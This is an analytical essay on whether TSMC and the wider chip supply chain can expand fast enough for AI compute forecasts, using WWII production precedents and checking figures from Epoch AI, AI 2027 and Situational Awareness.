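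Annual shipbuilding tonnage rose almost 17-fold between 1941 and 1943, while the number of shipyards only roughly doubled, from 40 at the end of 1941 to almost 80 at the end of 1943. Most of the remaining growth came from building each ship faster. The first Liberty ships, a standardised cargo design, took about 35 weeks to build. By December 1943 the average was 39 days, because yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, built large sections in advance and worked around the clock. At that pace, a yard building the same number of ships at a time delivers about six times as many a year as before.

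Aircraft plants also raised output faster than they added space. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history, the total weight of aircraft produced rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, or 2.6× a year. Floor space grew perhaps twelvefold, or nearly 1.9× a year, including space at subcontractors that had previously made other things. The main contractors' own space grew eight- or ninefold.

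Part of the growth in military aircraft production came from the industry switching from civilian to military aircraft. The industry built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military. If it built almost no civilian aircraft in 1944, the total number it built grew about 1.65× a year from 1940 to 1944, compared with 2.0× for military aircraft alone. Production measured by weight grew much faster than either figure because the aircraft also became much larger.

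### How a growth record fades

The aircraft figures show why a record growth factor rarely lasts. Each year's increase is divided by a larger base:

1941: 1 + 13,417 ÷ 6,028 = 3.2

1943: 1 + 37,758 ÷ 47,675 = 1.8

Manufacturers raised annual output by nearly three times as many aircraft in 1943 as in 1941, but the growth factor fell by almost half because they started from a level eight times as high. If output had grown by 3.2× in 1943, as it did in 1941, they would have built about 154,000 aircraft that year. President Roosevelt's target for 1943, which many people doubted, was 125,000, and the factories built 85,433.

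The expansion began from a very small base. The United States produced only 143 military aircraft in January 1939, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). A small base inflates growth even more at a single new plant. Ford's Willow Run factory delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, so its output grew by a factor of 54 in 1943 and 3.1 in 1944. The factor of 54 mostly reflects how late in 1942 Ford got the plant going.

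The slowdown in 1944 had other causes. Factories built about 12,000 fewer training aircraft and many more heavy bombers, which take far more work to build. Output of all other aircraft besides trainers still grew 1.3×. Shipyards also shifted toward military vessels, which carry little cargo for their size, so the cargo capacity they built fell in 1944 even though the total weight of the ships rose.

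An industry can grow faster after it has become larger. Solar manufacturers expanded capacity by 4% in 2013, starting from 58 GW, and by 54% in 2023, starting from 717 GW. Each doubling requires more money, workers and equipment than the one before, but an industry's access to all three can grow too.

### Could chipmakers do the same?

Wartime manufacturers didn't have to worry about finding customers. The US government had planned 12 million deadweight tons of shipping for 1942 and 1943 together. President Roosevelt raised this to 18 million in January 1942, and a month later the government added another 6 million, according to the United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943*. The government had also paid for seven new emergency shipyards. It cancelled contracts for 132 ships when the war ended, after the yards had served their purpose. A chipmaker that builds a fab normally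 bears much more of the risk that demand will fall, as it did in 2008 and 2009. Large advance orders from AI companies could reduce that risk, though a company is more likely than a government at war to fail to honour its orders.

The ability to convert civilian factories was the other great advantage. Once the government curtailed civilian production, car companies and thousands of smaller firms had plants, tools and workers to spare. Subcontractors produced about 30% of the weight of airframes and perhaps 40% of engines. Chip designers can similarly take over phone makers' wafers, but converting a car plant can't add to the supply of leading-edge wafers, because the plant would still need ASML's EUV machines.

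Switching from making cars to making aircraft was difficult even in 1942. Despite its resources, Ford started production later than most aircraft companies because car-making methods did not transfer easily to airframes.

Pressure to produce more also made factories more productive. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses records from individual wartime production lines to show that when the government ordered more aircraft, productivity rose mainly in plants that were already short of capacity. These plants improved their methods, outsourced more work and reduced absenteeism.

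Chipmakers probably have less room for gains of this kind. In 1940 aircraft companies assembled planes largely by hand, whereas modern fabs are highly automated and already run day and night. At least half of the dies typically work already, so perfect yields could at most double the number of good ones. Shipyards gained about three times as much by building faster.

Even with guaranteed orders and converted plants, aircraft companies ran short of experienced managers and engineers. The five leading airframe makers grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later. One study cited in *The Production Record* found that the time needed to build up management was among the main limits on how fast the companies could expand. Spending more money could not shorten that time much. A chipmaker opening many fabs at once would also need experienced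 people to run them.

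## What growth does Epoch AI assume, and on what grounds?

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) assumes that production of AI chips will grow by 30% to 100% a year while output of leading-edge wafers grows by 5% to 20%. Chip production can grow faster than wafer output for some years because AI chips started with a small share of the wafers.

Epoch AI asked whether developers could keep making their largest training runs four times bigger every year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably needed one ten-thousandth as many. Sixteen million H100 chips could complete the 2030 run in six months at 40% of their peak speed. If one developer can get about a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need close to 100 million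 H100-equivalents (H100e).

### How fast chip production can grow

Epoch AI treats packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main limits on chip production. It therefore bases its growth range of 30% to 100% on TSMC's recent and planned increases in CoWoS packaging capacity and on the expected growth in HBM. SK Hynix expected demand for HBM to grow 60% a year in the medium to long term, probably measured in revenue. The range applies to dies of a fixed size, so a package with two dies counts as two.

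Demand forecasts gave similar growth rates. In April 2024 TSMC expected its revenue from AI processors to more than double that year and to grow 50% a year over five years, according to Fierce Electronics (2024). Some of that growth would come from higher prices. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rises by 5 percentage points a year, and estimates that the number of chips would grow about 35% a year. It also cites AMD's forecast that sales of data-centre chips would grow 70% a year through 2027, which it converts to about 60% growth in volume.

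In the first conversion, the footnote's formula subtracts 5 points from 50%, which gives 45%, not the stated 35%. But the formula is too simple, and 35% is closer to the right answer. TSMC's operating margin was 42.6% in 2023, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, so 57.4 cents of each dollar of revenue went on costs. If a chip costs the same to make and the margin rises 5 points to 47.6%, the price must rise by a factor of 0.574 ÷ 0.524, or about 1.095. Revenue growth of 1.5× then means 1.5 ÷ 1.095 = 1.37 times as many chips, an increase of 37%.

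The assumption about margins has held up well. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives an operating margin of about 58%, up nearly 6 percentage points a year since 2023. The assumption of constant costs is weaker because larger chips and newer processes cost more, so the same revenue pays for fewer chips.

CoWoS capacity grew about 1.9× a year from 2023 to 2026, though the 2026 figure is an estimate. That three-year rate is close to the top of the range, but there is no precedent for similar growth over the six or seven years of the forecast.

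### The wafers behind the chips

Epoch AI's wafer projection starts from an estimate that TSMC was making 180,000 leading-edge wafers a month at the end of 2023 (130,000 at 5 nm and 50,000 at 3 nm). The prices behind this estimate are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a range of 100,000 to 330,000 a month. With growth of 5% to 20% a year, total production by 2030 comes to between 10 and 37 million wafers. For example, 2.2 million wafers in 2024 and growth of 12% a year would give about 22 million by the end of 2030.

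Annual growth of 5% would be a slow year for TSMC's total capacity, and 20% would slightly exceed its best year since 2009. But this range is cautious for the leading edge, where shipments grew by about a third a year from late 2023 to late 2025.

Epoch AI expects about 20% of these wafers to go to AI chips, which is a reasonable but rough guess. It cites projections by TSMC and others, but TSMC's projection, as Fierce Electronics quoted it, was that AI processors would bring in more than 20% of the company's *revenue* by 2028. Their share of advanced wafers could be larger, because processes of 7 nm and below brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer sales in 2024, and 20% of all revenue would be 29% of the sales from those processes. It could also be smaller, because AI customers pay for packaging as well as wafers.

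In Epoch AI's main forecast, wafer supply has little effect on chip production before 2030 because AI chips start with a small share of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer yields 28 working H100s, so the 2 million H100s expected for 2024 would need about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of TSMC's 5 nm output. At 60% growth a year, AI chips would need 1.2 million wafers in 2030, out of about 4.3 million if leading-edge output grows 12% a year.

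But AI chips other than the H100 also used leading-edge wafers. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the four largest US designers used about 11% of these wafers, which would be about 240,000 in 2024. If that number grew by 60% a year, it would reach 4 million in 2030, nearly all that TSMC would make. If chip production doubled every year, AI would need every leading-edge wafer by about 2028. AI would therefore reach the wafer limit much sooner than the 2024 forecast suggests, unless leading-edge output keeps growing faster than 20% a year.

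### From chips to one training run

Epoch AI assumes that each year's new chips perform 44% better than the previous year's. With 30% to 100% more dies each year, the computing power produced annually grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives growth of about 2.5× a year since 2024, which is within that range.

The 44% figure may double-count some silicon because chips have also become bigger, whereas Dean's 35% is for a fixed area of silicon. Over six years, chips become nine times as powerful at 44% a year and six times as powerful at 35%.

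Epoch AI estimates that a single training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. It multiplies the leading company's share of the chips by the fraction that company could devote to training. Google had the most AI chips at the start of 2024, about a third of the total. Epoch AI assumes that the leading company could devote 80% of its chips to training, on the reasoning that running last year's models takes as much computing power as training them did. If the computing power used for training quadruples every year, training the new model takes four times as much as running the old ones, or 80% of the total.

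Epoch AI's median estimate is 100 million H100e for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with an 80% confidence interval of 20 million to 400 million H100e. Even the low end would allow a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, half what the trend requires. Electricity is likely to become a limit before chips do. When the model includes power, the largest feasible run falls to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, just enough to stay on trend.

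If 100 million H100e is 26% of the world's stock, the whole stock is about 385 million. The same forecast puts the stock at the start of 2024 at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e. From the middle of that range, the stock would have to grow 2.1× a year to reach 385 million at the end of 2030, or 2.3× a year to reach it at the start of 2030.

For an upper bound, Epoch AI supposes that TSMC devotes all of its capacity at 5 nm and below to AI chips until 2030, with enough packaging and memory to match. The largest training run could then reach between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, roughly four to ten times the main forecast. Apple took about 90% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023, but this is only a partial precedent because it involved one new process in one year.

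### From investment to wafers

Epoch AI also estimates how much faster TSMC could expand if it spent more. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8%. If TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, in line with expected demand for AI servers, the same ratio would give

8% ÷ 15% × 50% ≈ 27%

growth in total capacity. This is only a hypothetical case, and the forecast itself stops at 20% for leading-edge wafers. Growth of 27% would be well above TSMC's best year since 2009, which was 17%, though below its expansion in 2000.

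The footnote describes a model in which production is proportional to capital spending raised to some power. Solving for that power gives ln 1.08 ÷ ln 1.15 = 0.55, and 1.5 raised to the power 0.55 is 1.25. So the model implies 25% rather than 27%, a minor difference.

The bigger problem is that capacity accumulates over years of capital spending. TSMC can add capacity every year with a constant budget, as long as it spends more than it needs to replace old equipment. In the model, a constant budget would mean no growth, and a smaller budget would mean less capacity. TSMC cut its spending by 14% in 2023 and 2% in 2024, according to TickerLeague, a site that compiles figures from company filings. Its capacity still grew by 6% in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

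The ratio also comes from a period when spending grew 15% a year, and there is no reason to expect it to hold when spending grows 50% a year. TSMC has raised spending about that fast before, for two or three years at a time. The table compares the capacity growth implied by the ratio with actual capacity growth, in most cases allowing two years for new equipment to start producing. All rates are per year.

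| Spending period | Growth in spending | Capacity growth implied by the ratio | Capacity growth that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2011 | 58% | 31% | 13% (2010–2013) |
| 2019–2021 | 41% | 22% | about 7% (2021–2023) |
| 2024–2026 | 38% | 20% | 3% in 2025, none planned for 2026 |

The spending figures are from TickerLeague, except for the 2026 budget of up to $56 billion, which is from Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, gave nearly the same figures for the second period, $14.9 billion in 2019 and $30 billion in 2021, according to Evertiq. Capacity then grew by about 1.2 million wafers in 2022, according to TSMC's *2022 Annual Report*. That was an increase of roughly 8%, and capacity grew another 6% in 2023.

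In the first two periods, capacity grew less than half as fast as the ratio implies. The first began during the financial crisis, when spending was very low, so some of the 58% was recovery. It is too early to judge the third, because most of the new facilities planned for 2025 will not have affected capacity yet. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* (2025) describes plans for nine that year, one of them for packaging, compared with an average of five a year from 2021 to 2024 and three a year before that.

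Each additional wafer of capacity has also become more expensive. Dividing TSMC's spending from 2009 through 2013 by the capacity it added between 2009 and 2014 gives about $9,000 per 12-inch wafer of annual capacity. The same calculation for 2014 to 2023 gives about $18,000. TSMC's planned 5 nm fab in Arizona was expected to cost around $12 billion and produce 20,000 wafers a month, according to AnandTech's *TSMC to Spend $100B on Fabs and R&D Over Next Three Years*. That is about $50,000 per wafer of annual capacity.

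These figures are not strictly comparable, because the two averages include older, cheaper processes as well as money spent on packaging and converting existing lines. But TSMC's accounts show the same trend. In TSMC's *Financial Highlights & Analysis*, the value of its property, plant and equipment rose 55% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, while its capacity grew about 15%. Some of the added value was in fabs that had not yet opened.

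At $50,000 a wafer, expanding TSMC's total capacity by 27% in one year would cost about $230 billion, four times its largest possible budget for 2026. Adding 27% to only the 3.4 million leading-edge wafers it shipped in 2025 would cost about $46 billion, and adding 20% would cost $34 billion. TSMC could afford either, at least at 5 nm prices. Its spending therefore can't be used to infer growth in total capacity, but Epoch AI's assumed growth of 5% to 20% in leading-edge wafers doesn't depend on that inference.

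### What changed in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that the total computing power of installed AI chips will keep growing 2.3× a year. That is faster than the roughly 1.8× a year that the history of DRAM suggests for memory measured in bits, but slower than the growth in 2025, when the total computing power of AI chips tripled.

The new rate is close to the one implied by the 2024 forecast, but it is not an independent check on how many chips factories can make, because Epoch AI does not model fabs, packaging or memory again. Epoch AI lists chip supply among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, but it extends the recent trend and cites orders and spending plans. Developers had already built clusters of more than 100,000 H100s, and the plans of AI developers and chipmakers supported further growth to at least 2028.

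By 2030, Nvidia's chips alone would perform 2.6 × 10²³ operations a second, as many as about 260 million H100s at their 16-bit speed or 130 million at their 8-bit speed.

The larger change is in the share of the world's chips that a single training run uses. The 2024 forecast allowed for 26% by 2030. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasts, which leaves room for training runs to grow 4× to 5× a year while total capacity grows 2.3×. It also found that large developers have used 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models, far more than the 20% the 2024 forecast assumed for 2030.

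Epoch AI expects that training runs may not get much longer, so training compute would have to grow mainly by using more computing power at once. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.3× a year and training compute grows 4×, the share of the stock used by one run rises from 2.5% to 40% in five years. If training compute grows 5× a year, that share would reach 120%, which is impossible. Developers could gain some time by using chips more efficiently or switching to shorter number formats, but 2.3× annual growth in the stock would still barely support the low end of the training forecast.

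By May 2026 Epoch AI was suggesting that computing capacity would grow 2× to 3× a year, because the largest cloud companies were increasing capital spending by about 70% a year and AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, growth of 4× a year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

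### Why longer lead times could slow growth

Second and Ho (2025) give a different argument for a slowdown in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The post appeared in September 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch AI's. They start from the premise that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. (Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, implies that investing $25 trillion immediately would be optimal, a result Second and Ho call dubious.) Investors are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to continue.

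Each round takes longer than the last because bigger expansions require slower kinds of construction. Epoch AI gives these estimates of the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the model:

| What the developer needs | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
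| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes about two years because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and installing it and raising yields takes more time. A new fab takes about three years to build, judging by TSMC's project in Arizona, and permits and other preparation can add to that. New fabs become necessary when a developer wants tens or hundreds of millions of chips, far more than existing plants can supply.

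Second and Ho conclude that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The accumulated delays would push that date to about 2035 and reduce average growth to roughly 1.5× a year.

The size of the effect is uncertain, and the post gives inconsistent estimates. Its main estimate is a year for each tenfold increase, but a later passage treats eight months as the expected figure and four months as plausible. Second and Ho also acknowledge that developers can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers could apply for permits before they have the money, and better forecasts of a model's earnings would let investors commit sooner.

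The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. Epoch AI found in November that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×, both faster than the 2.2× in the 2025 post. Spending is a poor measure of fab growth, because designers could still get more wafers from existing fabs. If a new fab does take four to five years, a fab that TSMC decided to build in late 2026 would open in 2030 or 2031, too late to make many of the chips forecast for 2030.

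## What growth do scenarios of AGI in the late 2020s assume?

Two widely read scenarios describe how companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, before 2030. In both, production of AI computing power at least doubles in most years, but they differ greatly in how many new fabs this takes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) relies on a forecast in which fab capacity grows by only about 15% a year. In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI chips need four times TSMC's entire leading-edge capacity by 2030. Much of the difference comes from how they treat improvements in chip performance.

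### The yearly figures behind AI 2027

Dean estimates that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 and will have 100 million in December 2027. The table gives the main figures, with chip area in units of one H100-sized chip.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (millions) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
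| Computing power produced (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| In use at year's end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Growth of the stock | – | 2.1× | 2.1× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Data-centre power (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110 billion | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

Dean's figures are consistent apart from some rounding. Multiplying area by performance per area gives the stated production of computing power in every year except 2026, when it gives 26 million H100e rather than 25 million. Dean assumes about 2 million H100e existed before 2023. Adding everything produced since gives 105 million by the end of 2027, but Dean also assumes chips last about four years. Removing the 4 million H100e from before 2024 leaves 101 million.

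The headline growth rate of 2.25× a year is slightly too low for its dates. Growing tenfold between the end of March 2025 and the end of December 2027, or 2.75 years, requires 2.31× a year. At 2.25×, the stock would reach 93 million instead of 100 million. In the table, the stock grows 2.27× a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, so Dean probably rounded that figure to 2.25×.

The estimate of 2024 output is a bigger source of uncertainty. Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped about 3 million H100e that year, based on a report that its ten largest customers bought 1.8 million and the assumption that they accounted for 60% of the total. Google, Amazon, AMD and others add roughly 2 million. If the true total for 2024 was 20% higher, output in 2027 would also be 20% higher at the same growth rates. Aschenbrenner's range for 2024 is 5 to 10 million, so a much larger error is possible.

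Dean extends Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35× a year in performance per area and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Dean projects that the Rubin GPU will perform 2.4 times as many operations per second as the B200, the chip it replaces. Dean attributes this to a die 1.2 times as large, a gain of 1.7× from moving to TSMC's 3 nm process, and 1.1× from other improvements. Those factors multiply to only 2.24, but the shortfall is too small to matter much over three years. It matters more that the biggest gain requires wafers made with a newer process, so AI chip designers can't achieve it with spare 5 nm capacity.

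### Why chip area grows 1.65× a year

Dean expects packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit chip production through 2027, and estimates that capacity for both will grow 2× a year, faster than industry plans and projections. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5× from 2023 to 2024, but planned growth of 1.6× a year through 2026. Memory makers had also reportedly expanded HBM production lines 2.5×, while SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6×.

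Dean then divides the growth factor by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing, including lower packaging yields, changes to production lines and the move from 8-layer memory stacks to 12 and then 16 layers:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67, rounded to 1.65

A chip needs both packaging and memory, so their growth factors don't multiply. If one grew more slowly than the other, it would limit growth in chip production.

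The reports of recent expansion give some support for the factor of 2, but Dean gives no data for the 1.2. The two adjustments almost cancel out, so the final rate is barely above the 1.6× that TSMC and SK Hynix were already projecting, and less aggressive than an assumption of annual doubling suggests.

The result is still sensitive to both choices. With no penalty for harder manufacturing, chip area would grow 2× a year and the world would have nearly 160 million H100e by the end of 2027. If packaging grew only as fast as TSMC had planned and the penalty still applied, the total would be about 63 million. (Both calculations keep Dean's 1.35× for performance and ignore retirements.)

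The penalty of 1.2 may be too small for memory. A stack with 16 layers uses twice as many memory dies as one with 8. If the industry moved from 8 to 16 layers over three years and kept the same number of stacks per unit of processor area, the number of memory dies needed per unit of area would grow by a factor of 1.26 each year. That exceeds 1.2 even before counting losses from lower yields. Designers could compensate by using fewer stacks, but AI developers generally want more memory per chip.

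### What AI 2027 expects from the fabs

In Dean's forecast, leading-edge wafers are not scarce before 2028. Dean estimates that TSMC made 2.5 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million H100-sized chips at 28 working chips per wafer, and that AI used about 3% of those wafers. The production lines reportedly ran at only 70% of capacity at times, which suggested plenty of slack.

Dean estimates that AI would need at most about 40% of this capacity in 2027, even if chip production doubled every year and TSMC built nothing new. But doubling 3% four times gives 48%. In the yearly table, where growth is slower, AI needs 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027, or 36% of the 2023 capacity. If capacity also grows 15% a year, the share falls to about 20%.

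After 2027, Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production from 1.65× to around 1.25× a year. With performance per area still improving 1.35× a year, the computing power produced would grow about 1.7× a year. But Dean's figures don't show why the slowdown would come so soon. If AI used 20% of the wafers in 2027 and its chip area kept growing 1.65× a year, it would use about 60% in 2030. The slowdown makes sense only if phone makers and other customers refuse to give up most of their wafers.

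Wafers became scarce earlier than Dean expected. SemiAnalysis, in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, already ranks TSMC's 3 nm wafers among the biggest constraints on AI computing power, ahead of the packaging and data-centre power shortages of earlier years.

### How much depends on the story

Dean describes the forecasts of chip production and ownership as relatively independent of the AI 2027 scenario. The later parts of the forecast, about how the leading company uses its chips, depend much more on rapid progress in AI.

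The scenario's AI progress has only a small direct effect on chip supply. Dean assumes that AI helps companies design specialised chips, which raises performance per area in 2027 to 2.4 times that of an H100, instead of the 2.2 times that the historical trend would give. Without this, the industry would make 55 million H100e that year instead of 60 million, and the stock would end the year at 95 million. Dean doesn't assume that AI speeds up fab construction or the expansion of packaging lines before the end of 2027.

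The story has a larger indirect effect through demand. In the forecast, spending on AI data centres rises from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1.55× a year. Chipmakers wouldn't expand so quickly without customers, and Dean expects those customers to be AI developers with fast-growing revenue. The leading company's revenue rises from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027 as it sells AI agents that can do the work of remote employees.

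Dean cites one precedent for this. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied how long the fastest-growing firms had taken to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. Four years would be a record, but FutureSearch found that the time had been falling and that four years would be on trend. This is evidence about customers' willingness to pay, not about factories, but it matters because a forecast based only on what suppliers can build will be too high if customers don't order the chips.

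The leading company's growth depends even more on the scenario's assumptions. Dean estimates that OpenAI was using about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's total. By the end of 2027, the scenario's leading company has 15 to 20 million H100e, or 15% to 20% of the total. Its computing power grows about 40-fold over the three years, while the world's stock grows about 12-fold. The rest of its growth comes from outbidding smaller companies and other countries for a larger share of the world's chips.

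In AI 2027, AI reaches superhuman ability during 2027, so nearly all of the scenario's chips are made in the period when Dean thinks wafers are plentiful. The scenario therefore requires packaging and memory to grow faster than fabs, but only for three years.

### Situational Awareness and the trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner starts from spending in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on computing power. He assumes that the largest training clusters grow about 3× a year and total investment in AI computing about 2× a year, and he calls the resulting figures rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

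| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Share of 2024 leading-edge wafer capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100 million | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 400% |

The wafer column rises in proportion to investment, at $20 billion for every percentage point of capacity (using the middle of the range for 2024). It therefore shows how many wafers AI would need if spending per wafer stayed at its 2024 level, not how many fabs could produce.

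The number of chips also rises in proportion to the number of wafers. Aschenbrenner estimates TSMC's capacity at 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and 100,000 at 3 nm, a total of 3 million a year, with about 35 H100s on each wafer. All those wafers would yield 105 million H100s, close to the table's figure of about 100 million for 2028. The table therefore includes no improvement in computing power per wafer between 2024 and 2028.

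This omission makes a large difference by 2030. If performance per area improved 1.35× a year, as Dean assumes, a wafer would provide six times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2024. Four times the 2024 capacity would then produce about 2.5 billion H100e, rather than many hundreds of millions. TSMC would need only two-thirds of its 2024 leading-edge capacity to supply the 420 million H100e implied by the table. So either the fab expansion is much larger than the stated output requires, or the stated output is much too low.

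Aschenbrenner suggests in the same chapter that computing power per dollar will improve by about 35% a year, so the omission doesn't reflect a belief that chips will stop improving. Interpolating between his figures for 2026 and 2028 gives about 50 million H100e for 2027, close to Dean's 60 million. But with no chip improvement, Aschenbrenner's total would require about 50 million H100-sized chips, while Dean's would require only 25 million.

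### Could TSMC expand that fast?

Taken at face value, the wafer column requires leading-edge capacity to grow 1.26× a year for six years if AI takes every wafer, or about 1.3× a year if other customers keep getting as many wafers as they did in 2024. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that TSMC had roughly doubled in the previous five years and would need to expand at least twice as fast, which means doubling at least every two and a half years, or growing at least 1.32× a year.

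Aschenbrenner measures TSMC's past growth by revenue, which includes price increases, so this comparison overstates it. The company's total wafer capacity grew only about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. The closest precedent for growth of 1.3× a year is TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm shipments, which recently grew by a third a year, but for two years rather than six.

Aschenbrenner expects TSMC to need dozens of new "Gigafabs", each costing around $20 billion and processing 100,000 wafers a month. But at 35 chips per wafer, one such fab could make 42 million H100-sized chips a year, so ten would be enough for 420 million. His cost per fab also looks too low. TSMC expected its planned 5 nm fab in Arizona to cost $50,000 per wafer of annual capacity. At that rate, one Gigafab would cost $60 billion and ten would cost $600 billion, before any spending on memory and packaging. Aschenbrenner's total of more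 than $1 trillion for the whole expansion is therefore reasonable, even though his number of fabs and cost per fab are not.

The chapter gives several reasons to think suppliers can keep up. AI used less than 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2024, so it could grow for years by taking a larger share. Packaging and memory were the tightest limits in the near term, but Aschenbrenner considered their supply comparatively easy to expand and noted that TSMC was already building new packaging plants. He thought electricity was probably a more serious constraint than chips.

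Most of the historical evidence in the chapter concerns spending, not production. Aschenbrenner compares AI investment of $1 trillion in 2027, about 3% of US GDP, with earlier building booms. British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, or roughly 4% a year. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. The Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years.

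These are good precedents for spending $1 trillion in a year, but not for the $8 trillion in the table for 2030, which would be nearly 30% of US GDP at the time of writing. Aschenbrenner mentions that China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades, but that figure covers the whole economy, including housing, roads and factories. He adds in a footnote that spending more than $10 trillion a year would start to become plausible if AGI substantially increased economic growth. The figures for the end of the decade therefore depend partly on AGI arriving, while those up to about 2027 are based on sales, orders and capital spending.

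In this scenario, AGI doesn't require the expansion. Aschenbrenner thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence. The projected cluster for 2028 has about 10 million H100e, roughly what Aschenbrenner thought the whole industry might ship in 2024. TSMC could supply that many chips without building a new fab.

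Aschenbrenner's main worry about chips was that TSMC might not try to expand fast enough. The company expected AI demand to grow by 50% a year, which multiplies it by 11 over six years, whereas doubling every year multiplies it by 64. More recently, Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* makes a similar complaint, calling TSMC a brake on an AI industry in which demand already exceeds supply. TSMC has good reason to be more cautious than its customers because it has to pay for the fabs, so evidence about engineering can't rule out this limit.

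### The 2026 revisions

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, June 2026) bases its estimates on the work of the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, but assumes slower growth after 2027. It reports that the Project's 2025 forecast had AI data centres reaching 435 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. *Europe 2031* instead forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, because of supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography.

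Those figures are for different years, so comparing them understates the reduction. In an earlier draft, Juijn and colleagues said that the AI Futures Project's newest forecast was 300 GW by 2030, and that they had extended it by a year to get 373 GW. The forecast for 2030 therefore fell from 435 to 300 GW, or by 31%.

The reduction in growth is even larger, because the new forecast starts from a higher level. Dean had expected 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Juijn and colleagues put the actual capacity at about 30 GW. Reaching 435 GW by the end of 2030 from Dean's 15 GW would take growth of almost 2× a year, while reaching 300 GW from 30 GW would take 1.6×.

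The older figure of 435 GW also doesn't fit the slowdown that Dean had forecast for the years after 2027. Dean's table adds 33 GW in 2027, and Dean assumes that computing power per watt improves 1.26× a year. If chip area then grew 1.25× a year, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow by

1.25 × 1.35 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 1.34× a year

and the total would reach about 245 GW at the end of 2030. With chip area still growing 1.65× a year, it would reach about 405 GW. The 435 GW forecast therefore looks like a continuation of the growth before 2028. The revised 300 GW is lower than that, but still above what Dean's expected slowdown would give.

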